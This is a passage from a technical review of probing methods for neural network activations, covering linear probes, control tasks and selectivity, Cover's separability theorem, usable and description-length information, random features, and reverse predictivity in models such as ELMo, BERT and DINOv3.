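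The proof assumes a vector w whose dot product with the activation vector depends only on the feature's value. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, their activation vectors have the same dot product with w, so the vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues split each activation vector into a part that carries the feature and a part perpendicular to w, and take the subspace that the feature-carrying parts span.

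This is close to circular as an explanation of why linear probes succeed, because the definition of a communicable feature already requires that a weighted sum can recover it, and the theorem derives what follows from that. The subspace also doesn't have to belong to a separate variable. A linear probe can read any labelling of the combinations in the lookup table, so even labels assigned by coin toss would satisfy the definition and have an invariant subspace, as long as two combinations shared a label.

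In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small multilayer network in place of the linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. (Guessing would give about 1%.) In some other training runs, the representations of the numbers formed a circle, a pattern known from earlier work on modular arithmetic, and the linear probe succeeded. So a network can do a task well using a code that linear probes mostly can't read, as long as the part of the network that reads it is nonlinear.

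The architectural argument for a linear probe is weaker at intermediate layers, because an ordinary transformer block contains a small multilayer network that reads from the residual stream. A feature that only this network uses need not be linearly readable.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure whether changing one variable moves the activations in the same direction whatever the value of another variable. This is closer to the question about separate variables. Their score, α, is the cosine of the angle between the movements at two values of the other variable. For the variable a, α is 1 in code A, where the two movements are identical, 0 in code B, where they are perpendicular, and −1 in code C, where they are opposite.

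For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities, Yang and colleagues solve for α throughout training. They assume that the output weights are always at their best values and that the data have certain symmetries. Let ν be the strength of the product term ab relative to the strength of a itself, so that ν is 0 in code A and 1 in code B. If the inputs have the value ν₁ and the training targets have ν₂, then α ends up at

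(1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂)).

When the targets give each variable separately, ν₂ is 0 and α reaches 1, however mixed the inputs are. With inputs like code B (ν₁ = 1) and targets with ν₂ = ¼, α ends at ⅓. More depth raises α if the targets are less mixed than the inputs. In the same example, α would reach 0.52 in the last of five hidden layers, compared with 0.6 for the targets themselves.

Earlier theory, including that of Jiang and colleagues, predicted perfect alignment at the end of training, but Yang and colleagues report that networks seldom reach it in practice. In a deep image network they trained on pictures of coloured shapes, α rose, fell and then levelled off well below 1. Nonlinearities are part of the reason. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide layers, two common types of activation function can only weaken a positive α. When they removed the nonlinearity from the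 block just before the probe in the language model Gemma 4, α rose for all 18 of the translation concepts they tested, such as English to Spanish.

The shortfall can make a probe less accurate on objects unlike those it was trained on. If a probe for shape is trained on red objects and tested on blue ones, and its scores are roughly normally distributed, its error rate on the blue objects is about Φ(−rα). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is half the distance between the shape classes among blue objects, divided by the spread of the scores. With r = 2, the error rate is 2.3% when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5, and 50% when α is 0. The probe could be highly accurate on red objects in all three cases.

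### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. If probing is supposed to find out how much information a representation holds about a property, they argue, then the quantity to estimate is mutual information, and a probe provides a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

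Here T is the label, R is the activation vector and H_q(T|R) is the probe's cross-entropy in bits. The two sides differ by the average gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A better probe narrows that gap, so the researcher should use the best one available, however complex. They consider it a false choice to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has merely learned the task.

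Pimentel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the language model BERT. If BERT never gives exactly the same vector to two different words in context, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. By the data processing inequality, the vectors then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would measure a property of language rather than of BERT. They accept this result and say that it casts doubt on probing as a scientific endeavour.

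Their experiments compare BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best. English part-of-speech labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText left 0.39, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT did better on part-of-speech labels in only five of eleven languages, by less than 9%. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%.

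In the other six languages, the measured part-of-speech gain was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. BERT's vectors contained the information, but the best of 50 flexible probes failed to extract all of it from the training data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a rigorous account of "ease of extraction", though they grant that simple probes may reveal whether later parts of a system can easily use the information.

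Later work in the same tradition has the same problem. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) ranks probes by their estimates of mutual information, but acknowledges that this ranking does not fully match the aim of finding which neurons carry a property. The choice of baseline matters less than the dispute over it suggests. Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, and degrade the representation instead, but *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two kinds of control are equivalent when both are random.

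### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition of what can be extracted easily. Choose a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average of −log₂ p that any reader in the family can achieve when it sees X, where p is the probability it gives to the correct value of Y. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average without X. The usable information is

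I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The two camps estimate the same kind of quantity for different families V. If V contains every possible reader, the quantity is ordinary mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate. If V contains only linear classifiers, a linear probe's cross-entropy estimates it. For a suitable family of linear regressions, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of the property.

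An encrypted message about an enemy's plans has as much mutual information with those plans as the plain text does, because a spy with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For any realistic reader, though, its usable information is close to zero until someone decrypts it. Computation can therefore create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not apply to this kind of information.

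The small codes give exact numbers. The property is whether a and b agree, and the four combinations of a and b are equally likely. The table shows the information in bits.

| Layer | Any reader | Linear probe | Linear probe, weight vector no longer than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A: (a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two neurons computed from code A, as above | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (a, b, 0.1ab) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
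| Code B: (a, b, ab) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

On code A, a linear probe can do no better than give both answers a probability of one half every time. Its loss is then 1 bit per example, the same as guessing without the activations. The two neurons computed from code A hold less information in total, but a linear probe can use everything they hold about agreement. In the third row, a weight of 10 on the last neuron gives scores of 1 and −1. The correct answer then gets a probability of 0.73, so the loss is 0.45 bits and the usable information is 0.55 bits. Limiting the weights makes the difference between "faint" and "clear" measurable.

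Restricted families also have a statistical advantage. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with many entries. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple families the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Giving every sentence its own arbitrary number would preserve all the information about its grammar, but the numbers would be less useful than BERT's vectors. The paper concludes that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. Choosing a family of probes means making a hypothesis about the form in which the network encodes the property, and the paper does not claim that any one family is correct.

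Researchers usually compare layers by subtracting the score of a probe on plain word vectors from the score of a probe on each layer. This lowers a layer's result for losing information that the word alone reveals, even if the layer has gained other information from the context. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the second probe both the word vector and the layer, so the difference measures only what the layer adds. In the language model ELMo, the usual method gives 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. The new method gives 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word vector already supplied. All of these probes were linear, so the result depends on the probe's inputs even when the type of probe is fixed.

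Keeping the probe linear prevents it from multiplying neurons' activations together or using one neuron as a switch for another, so it cannot work out from code A whether a and b agree. It can still add up small contributions from thousands of neurons, and with that many weights it can memorise a lot, so researchers also use control tasks. The restriction also doesn't reveal how the variables are arranged, since a linear probe extracts the full bit about a both from code A, where α is 1, and from the lookup table, where α is 0.

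## Accuracy that comes from chance or from the probe

Premise 1 is that a probe's accuracy comes from the activations, not from chance or from the probe's own learning. A theorem about hyperplanes shows exactly how much freedom a linear probe has to fit labels unrelated to the network.

### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

Take N points in a space of d dimensions, and a boundary that has to pass through the origin. There are 2^N ways to divide the points between two classes. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Then the number of linearly separable labellings is exactly

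S(N, d) = 2·Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(N−1, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The theorem carries the name of Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already proved it a year earlier and credited several previous proofs.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding one new point to N old ones. If a boundary that produces a given labelling of the old points can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so that labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so S(N, d−1) of the S(N, d) old labellings extend in two ways. Hence S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the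 formula.

For ten points in five dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 2 × (1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126) = 512 of the 1,024 labellings, or half. The share is always one half when the number of points N is twice the number of dimensions d, and Cover proposed 2d as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. In high dimensions, the share drops abruptly around 2d points, from nearly all labellings when there are somewhat fewer points to almost none when there are somewhat more.

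An offset gives a probe one more free parameter, which counts as an extra dimension. The four corners of a square therefore have S(4, 3) = 14 separable labellings, the number given earlier. For the eight corners of a cube, the formula gives 128, but the true number is 104 because some sets of four corners lie in one plane, so the corners are not in general position.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 2,400 statements, labelled true or false, at a layer with 5,120 neurons. There are fewer statements than dimensions, so the sum runs over every way of choosing from N−1 things and S equals 2^N, which means that a hyperplane can separate the statements under any labelling. Even if the researcher chose each label by tossing a coin, some linear probe would get every training label right.

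This calculation assumes general position, which activations may not satisfy. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, prove that fewer labellings are separable without it, and that the capacity depends on how many dimensions the data span, not on the number of neurons. If the 2,400 activation vectors lay in a subspace of 200 dimensions, the capacity would be about 400 points and practically no random labelling would be separable. A perfect training score would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but few researchers check how many dimensions their activations span, and they have an easier remedy.

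### What held-out inputs settle

If coin tosses also decide the labels of the test statements, the probe's weights can't be related to those labels, so its expected test accuracy is 50%, however well it fits its training data. With 600 test statements, luck seldom moves the score by more than four percentage points. Picking the best of 40 layers would raise the expected score to about 54% if the layers' scores were independent. Luck therefore doesn't explain a held-out accuracy of 90%.

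*To See or To Please* (2026) reports such a test on three models that process images and text. Probes trained on 1,000 activation vectors with random labels averaged 47.8% to 48.6% accuracy on held-out vectors, and accuracy did not exceed 53% at any layer of any model. The same kind of probe distinguished ordinary images from noise images with at least 99% accuracy at each model's best layer.

A probe can succeed on new inputs even when its training labels constrain it very little. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if boundaries that fit the training data can put it in either class. For ten points in five dimensions, 260 of the 512 separable labellings leave a new point in general position ambiguous. For 2,400 points in 5,120 dimensions, all of them do. Cover deliberately left two things out of the analysis: members of a category tend to lie close together, and training methods tend to place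 the boundary midway between the categories. A probe that classifies new statements correctly must be benefiting from such regularities, and the clustering is a property of the activations.

Many probes fit their training data without finding a pattern that holds on new data. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 multilayer probes ranked the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 95% of the time on their training sets. On test data, 165 of them did so at least half the time, and the other 426 did so less than 10% of the time. The paper credits Hewitt and Liang's control task with guarding against this kind of failure, but the test scores alone were enough to reveal it.

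A probe can also fail on new inputs because its training set was too small. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a control measure for probes trained in 5,376 dimensions rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 to 852 examples. With too many dimensions for the number of examples, a probe can miss a readable variable as well as appear to find one that isn't there.

### Test inputs that are not really new

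Researchers usually split their data by sentence, so many words appear in both the training and test sets. A probe that can identify the word "river" from its activation vector can memorise that "river" was labelled a noun in training and apply that label wherever the word appears in the test set. It would score well on held-out sentences without having found anything that nouns share. Similarly, a probe trained on statements about cities may learn that those mentioning Lyon tend to be true. Randomly splitting the tokens of a single text causes the same problem, because their activation vectors are often similar and near-copies end up in both sets.

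Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can gain from recurring words. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. Start with the real task, here giving each word in a collection of English sentences one of 45 part-of-speech tags.
2. For each word in the vocabulary, draw a tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
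3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context, in training and test sentences alike.
4. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on these labels.
5. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

If "river" is randomly assigned the tag "adverb", it keeps that tag wherever it occurs. No rule connects one word's tag to another's, so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. At best, it can tag every word that occurred in training correctly and guess the rest.

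Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, which has two contextual layers above its word vectors. Their main results, in per cent, were:

| Layer and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First layer, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First layer, one hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Second layer, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

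The linear probe predicted the arbitrary tag correctly for 71% of held-out tokens. It would have scored near chance if each example had its own random label, so this score comes from words that appear in both the training and test sentences. The probe has about 46,000 weights, which let it memorise a lot. The multilayer probe has over a million and memorised far more, yet it scored only a tenth of a point higher on the real task. That gain is poor evidence that the layer holds part-of-speech information in a nonlinear form.

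Multilayer probes can be more selective than this. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 lowered accuracy on the control task by 12 points, but on the real task by only 0.1. Dropout, which randomly turns off some of a probe's inputs and neurons during training, was then the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control version randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to yourself, to the first word, or to the last word. The multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. The multilayer probe's lead of about three points on the real task may reflect real nonlinear information, but its capacity to memorise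 could also explain the lead.

### Why the less accurate layer was more selective

Several studies had concluded from probe accuracy that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer but 5.4 points more selective, because its accuracy on the control task was six points lower.

Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors. Knowing the word helps a great deal in predicting its part of speech, since most words nearly always have the same one. The first-layer probe may therefore owe its small lead to memorising which part of speech goes with each word. A probe on the second layer has less access to word identity and must rely more on what the layer has computed from the context.

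This is a reason to distrust the accuracy ranking, but not to reverse it. A layer can become more selective simply by retaining less information about the word's identity. Conditional probing, which always gives the probe the word vector, shrinks the first layer's lead but does not remove it.

### Objections to control tasks

A high control accuracy shows only that a probe could have memorised the real labels. If the layer has a direction that separates nouns from verbs, a probe able to store thousands of arbitrary tags may still use that direction because it is easier to learn. Low selectivity therefore does not settle where the accuracy comes from. High selectivity rules out memorised words, but the probe may still be reading something that merely accompanies the label, such as the ending of a word. Barez and colleagues accept the point about low selectivity, but they go too far in taking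 high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

Pimentel and colleagues see no real choice between these explanations. They are right about information, because even a probe that looks up a word's tag has to identify the word from the activations. But such a probe gets the tag from its training labels, so its success is not evidence that the network stores the tag.

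The method also assumes that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. The linear probe's control accuracy was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one, and a multilayer probe's was 69.6% and 45.7%. Their own method, which trains a prefix that leads the model itself to output the tag, fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. It had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model. Yet it learned almost nothing on the real task from the random model, which suggests that it does the least learning of its own. Control accuracy evidently measures how easily a given probe can read word identity from a given layer. Selectivity is therefore useful for comparing probes on one layer, but harder to interpret across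 layers or methods.

Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's, so it can exceed the real probe's score or fall below zero. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity exceeded the real probe's score on some tasks because the control probe's score on unseen words was negative. For two properties of grammatical trees, selectivity rose steadily during the language model's training but remained negative throughout. Reporting both probes' scores makes such values easier to interpret.

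Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to design them for properties of whole sentences. A sentence rarely occurs twice, so the researcher has to find something else that recurs and assign the random labels to that.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ p bits. Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one.

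In the online version of the code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. With K possible labels, each label in the first block takes log₂ K bits, because all labels are treated as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next block in fewer bits. They retrain after each block on everything sent so far, until Bob has all the labels. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and later blocks were progressively larger.

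In an invented example, eight yes-or-no labels are split into blocks of two, two and four. The first block always takes 2 bits. For a property that is easy to find, the probe might give each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total of 2.6 bits. For arbitrary labels that it has to memorise, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.75, for a total of 5.7 bits. Both probes might eventually fit all eight labels perfectly, but the one that learns more slowly has a longer code.

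A variational version adds the number of bits needed to describe the weights, at whatever precision the task requires, to the number needed to encode the labels. A probe that needs many precise weights has a long code even if it is accurate.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

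| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Code: real | Code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones. A word vector identifies the word, and each word has one fixed random tag, but a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb and has the same vector either way. The accuracies are therefore misleading, but the code lengths rank the two tasks correctly, with a much longer code for the random tags. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth over ten settings, accuracy on this layer was misleading in eight of them and code length in none. In the variational version, which prunes neurons the probe doesn't need, the probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 neurons in its last two prunable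 layers, while the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137.

Code length and accuracy both rank ELMo's first layer above its second for real tags, while selectivity ranks the second higher. This supports the view that the second layer is more selective because it retains less information about word identity, rather than because it encodes parts of speech better.

Description length does not solve the problem of recurring words, though. Words from early blocks recur in later ones, so their memorised tags take fewer bits to send. On the word vectors, even the random tags took only about a seventeenth of the bits that blind guessing would need. A short code is therefore evidence of a regularity in the activations only when compared with the code for a suitable control. Belinkov notes that the result still depends on the probe and the dataset.

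### Shuffling the labels but keeping the shortcut

Researchers have since adapted control tasks to the shortcuts in their own data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, work through questions step by step. They copied the activation vector of each token in this reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied vector. Its AUROC over 25 tasks averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

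Tokens from one chain of reasoning resemble each other, so Mehrafarin and Konstas split the data by question to avoid testing a probe on a chain used to train it. A probe could still do well by detecting a token's position, because vectors from early in a chain lead to the right answer more often than later ones.

One of their controls gives all vectors at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The other shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, so every position keeps its exact success rate but the labels no longer show which questions succeeded. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.62 on the random position labels and 0.55 on the shuffled labels. Position therefore accounts for little of the real probe's 0.84. The real probe beat the shuffled control on all 25 tasks in both models, although the margin for Qwen on a causal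 judgement task was only 0.04 and the probe was close to chance.

These controls would not detect a probe that reads how easy the question is. An easy question may succeed at many positions, and the shuffle breaks the link between ease and success along with all the others. Whether such a probe has found the variable it was trained for falls under premise 3.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same principle to labels that change step by step along a sequence, such as whether a running count is odd or even. It moves whole series of labels from one sequence to another, rather than shuffling single labels, to preserve how they change along the sequence. The control probes scored no better than position alone allows (about 50% on the odd-or-even task), while the real probes were almost perfect.

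Other studies add a classifier that never sees the activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one on strings of three to five characters from the input text, alongside a shuffled-label control. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for test questions that appeared in a model's training data, requires the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. If a text-only classifier matches the probe's accuracy, that accuracy is no evidence that the network has computed anything beyond the wording.

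### The checks that make premise 1 safe

How the researcher splits the data matters most. If no test word occurs in the training data, a control probe can only guess, so memorised words cannot explain a high score on the real task. The same holds for cities, documents or chains of reasoning, provided each one appears only in the training data or only in the test data. Holding out combinations of a and b would also expose the coin-toss labels in code B, which a probe can predict only for combinations it has already seen.

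Researchers cannot always test a probe on words that were absent from its training data. English has few articles and prepositions, and they recur in almost every text, so a part-of-speech study cannot hold them all out. The researcher then needs a control that keeps the overlap between training and test words but randomises the labels. They should train the same probe on it with the same settings and report its score beside the real one. An untrained copy of the network is another baseline, since random layers can also make a property readable.

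If the probe's real score is well above the control score and beats a constant guess by more than sampling error, premise 1 is reasonably safe from the shortcuts that the split and the control test for. In that case, the probe has found a pattern in the activations that holds for new inputs, though many different codes might produce the same pattern.

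## Accuracy that comes from a rich mixture of features

The lookup table, with one neuron for each combination of two bits, is a theoretical counterexample to Premise 2, the premise that a linear probe can read a variable only if the variable has its own direction or subspace. How much this counterexample matters depends on how often real networks produce similar codes. They can do so very easily, because random weights are enough if the network is wide.

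### Why random features make so much readable

Take two bits a and b, each 1 or −1, and a neuron that adds them and replaces a negative result with zero. Its output is 2 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, which equals (1 + a + b + ab)/2. The ab term comes from the nonlinearity, even though nobody designed the neuron to compute that product. The output of a neuron with random weights usually contains an ab term too. With three of these random neurons, a linear probe can generally find weights that cancel the a and b terms and leave the product, so it can fit any labelling of the four combinations of a and b.

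The same effect works for continuous inputs. In 2007, Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, turned it into a practical method. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two inputs, such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel machine predicts a property of a new input x from its similarities to the training inputs,

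c₁k(x₁, x) + c₂k(x₂, x) + …,

and with enough training data it can approximate any function. It is slow on large datasets, so Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with random features.

Each feature has the form √2 cos(ω·x + b), where ω is a random vector and b a random number between 0 and 2π. For the kernel above, the entries of ω come from a bell curve. Neither ω nor b depends on the property to be predicted. If we multiply a feature's value at x by its value at y and average over all possible draws of ω and b, the result is exactly k(x, y). Let z(x) be a list of D such features, each divided by √D. When D is large, the dot product z(x)·z(y) is therefore close to k(x, y). Putting this into the kernel machine's prediction gives

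(c₁z(x₁) + c₂z(x₂) + …)·z(x),

which is a fixed list of weights multiplied by the random features. A linear probe on the random features can therefore do almost anything the kernel machine can.

On a dataset of 32,000 records, Rahimi and Recht got a test error of 14.9% using 500 random cosine features and ridge regression, compared with 15.1% for an exact kernel machine. On a forest-cover dataset, 5,000 random features gave an error of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. They found that cosine features do well when a task mostly requires smooth interpolation between examples, but do worse when it requires memorising many local details.

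Kutluozen and colleagues give a bound on the number of features needed. To read k variables with an average squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw, it is enough to have

d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ)

features. K limits the size of each feature before scaling, and R measures how complicated the variables are relative to the kernel. The proof writes each variable as a weighted average over all possible random features. A random sample of d features approximates that average, with an expected squared error of at most K²R²/d per variable. Doubling the number of features halves this bound. A variable that changes abruptly has a large R and may need far more features than any real layer has, so the theorem does not settle what happens at practical widths.

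### What an untrained network already makes readable

Probing an untrained copy of a network directly tests how much its architecture makes readable without learning. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) ran this test on a network that generates molecules, probing it for their physical and chemical properties. Probes on a copy with random weights scored almost the same as probes on the trained network, using the same 32,054 molecules. Yet only the trained network could generate molecules that were both high-scoring and possible to synthesise, so training had an effect that the probes could not detect.

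Kutluozen and colleagues found a more mixed result when they probed DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, on computer-drawn faces. Probes could read the face's position, size and skin colour as well from an untrained copy as from the trained model, with R² above 0.85. For eye colour and the shapes of the eyes and mouth, R² was at most 0.23 on the untrained copy and between 0.67 and 0.99 on the trained one. Probes on the untrained copy could read only the large features, which change many pixels.

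*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) probes for semantic roles (who did what to whom) and credits them to pre-training only if a probe scores higher on the trained network than on one with the same architecture and random weights. This is a sound test of whether training helped, but training could raise a probe's score by producing a richer mixture of features, without giving the variable a direction of its own.

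### Predicting the activations from the variables

Kutluozen and colleagues work with images whose generating variables, or latents, they know. Their strictest standard for a network is the linear world model, in which the activation vector f(x) has the form

f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x).

Here z̃(x) contains the latents, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. W gives each of them a direction, μ is a constant, and ε(x) is everything else in the activations. The remainder ε(x) must be uncorrelated with the latents, and its variance must be at most σ² times the variance that the latents contribute. When σ² is 0, the activations are an exact linear image of the latents. At the opposite extreme, which the paper calls a kernel machine, the latents are linearly readable but most of the variance comes from ε(x).

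To place a network between these extremes, the researchers turn the probe around. They fit a linear map W_rev that predicts the activations from the latents, and compute

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²,

where E is the average over inputs. This is reverse predictivity, the share of the activations' variance that the latents predict linearly. Suppose two neurons each store one latent and 98 others carry unrelated signals of the same variance. An ordinary probe reads both latents perfectly, so the forward R² is 1, but R²_rev is only 0.02.

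A low value is not always a fault in the code. If 100 independent bits each have a neuron of their own, any one of them predicts just 1% of the variance, however cleanly the layer stores it. The researchers therefore calculate a ceiling. The principal components of the activations are orthogonal directions ordered by the variance along them, and λ₁, λ₂, … are those variances. A linear prediction from r independent latents varies in at most r dimensions, and no r dimensions hold more variance than the first r components. Hence

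R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d).

In the example of 100 bits, the ceiling for one bit is also 0.01, so the bit reaches all of it.

Spectral concentration measures whether the latents account for the leading components, regardless of how much variance each component has. The researchers keep the first r components, rescale each to a variance of 1, and compute reverse predictivity on the result. They also train probes on images in one drawing style and test them on another style. A linear world model with a small σ² should do well on all of these measures, so a low score rules out such a model, although a high score does not establish that there is one.

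### Equal probe scores in a simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the measures on a small network. Two latents, drawn from a square, passed through 256 random cosines and then a two-layer network. The researchers left some of these networks untrained and trained others to report the latents through a linear readout. At a width of 1,024 neurons, the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
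|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained, no penalty on weights | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained, with a penalty on weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The forward probe's R² did not distinguish the three networks, since even the untrained network's was close to 1 by a width of about 100. The first two principal components held 99.6% of the variance in the penalised network, compared with about 25% in the untrained one. When plotted, the penalised network's activations formed a flat image of the square, while the untrained network's lay on a saddle-shaped surface.

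The penalty matters because a readout needs large weights to recover a latent from a direction with little variance. Penalising those weights pushes the latents into the directions with the most variance. Without the penalty, the network solved the task equally well, but about a fifth of its variance was unrelated to the latents. This is a reason not to expect linear world models in large pre-trained networks, which train on other objectives and have many more variables to represent.

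### DINOv3 between the two extremes

For the main experiment, the researchers generated 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, and drew each scene in two styles, underwater and Western. They probed DINOv3 for the twelve coordinates of the people and animals. The model's output for each image has 768 entries.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
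| Forward R², penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling, underwater style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The coordinates predict only 18% of the variance of the activations, about a third of the maximum possible, even though a forward R² of 0.88 would ordinarily pass as good evidence that the model represents position. The trained model is still far from a random mixture. Its first 17 principal components contain 90% of the variance that the coordinates predict, while the untrained copies need 55 to 59 components to reach the same share.

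The untrained copy's forward score doubled when the researchers chose the probe's penalty by cross-validation. Its activations vary much less than the trained network's, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty keeps those weights small. A comparison with an untrained network can therefore exaggerate the effect of training unless the researcher tunes the penalty for each probe.

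Probes trained on one style partly worked on the other. When the output was averaged over the picture, the correlation between predicted and true coordinates fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues regard this as their strongest sign that training produced shared directions for position, because the gap between the two models remained after the change of style. However, even after rescaling the predictions to suit the new style, R² for DINOv3's standard output was just 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The pattern did not hold for every model. For CLIP, which learned from images and captions, the untrained copy transferred almost as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34), and an untrained ResNet-50 did better than the trained one.

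The results were similar for photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The trained versions of DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and the untrained versions reached 7% to 11%.

### What low and high reverse predictivity can mean

A variable that accounts for little of a layer's variance can still be important to the network. If a later layer multiplies a low-variance direction by 100, that direction may decide the output, but reverse predictivity measured on the earlier layer would still be low. The measure also undervalues features that are rarely active or share directions with other features. A variable stored along a curve scores low too, even if it is stored faithfully. Hue is circular, so a network might store it on a ring, which a straight-line fit from hue 0 to hue 1 can't follow.

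A high score can be just as misleading. In simple pictures of one object against a plain background, the object's position, size and colour account for most of the variation in the pixels. On one such set, the raw pixels had a reverse predictivity of 0.84. On another, an untrained DINOv3 scored 0.61 and the trained one scored 0.09, although the trained one was much easier to probe. By this measure, an untrained network that stays close to its input can look more like a linear world model than a trained one.

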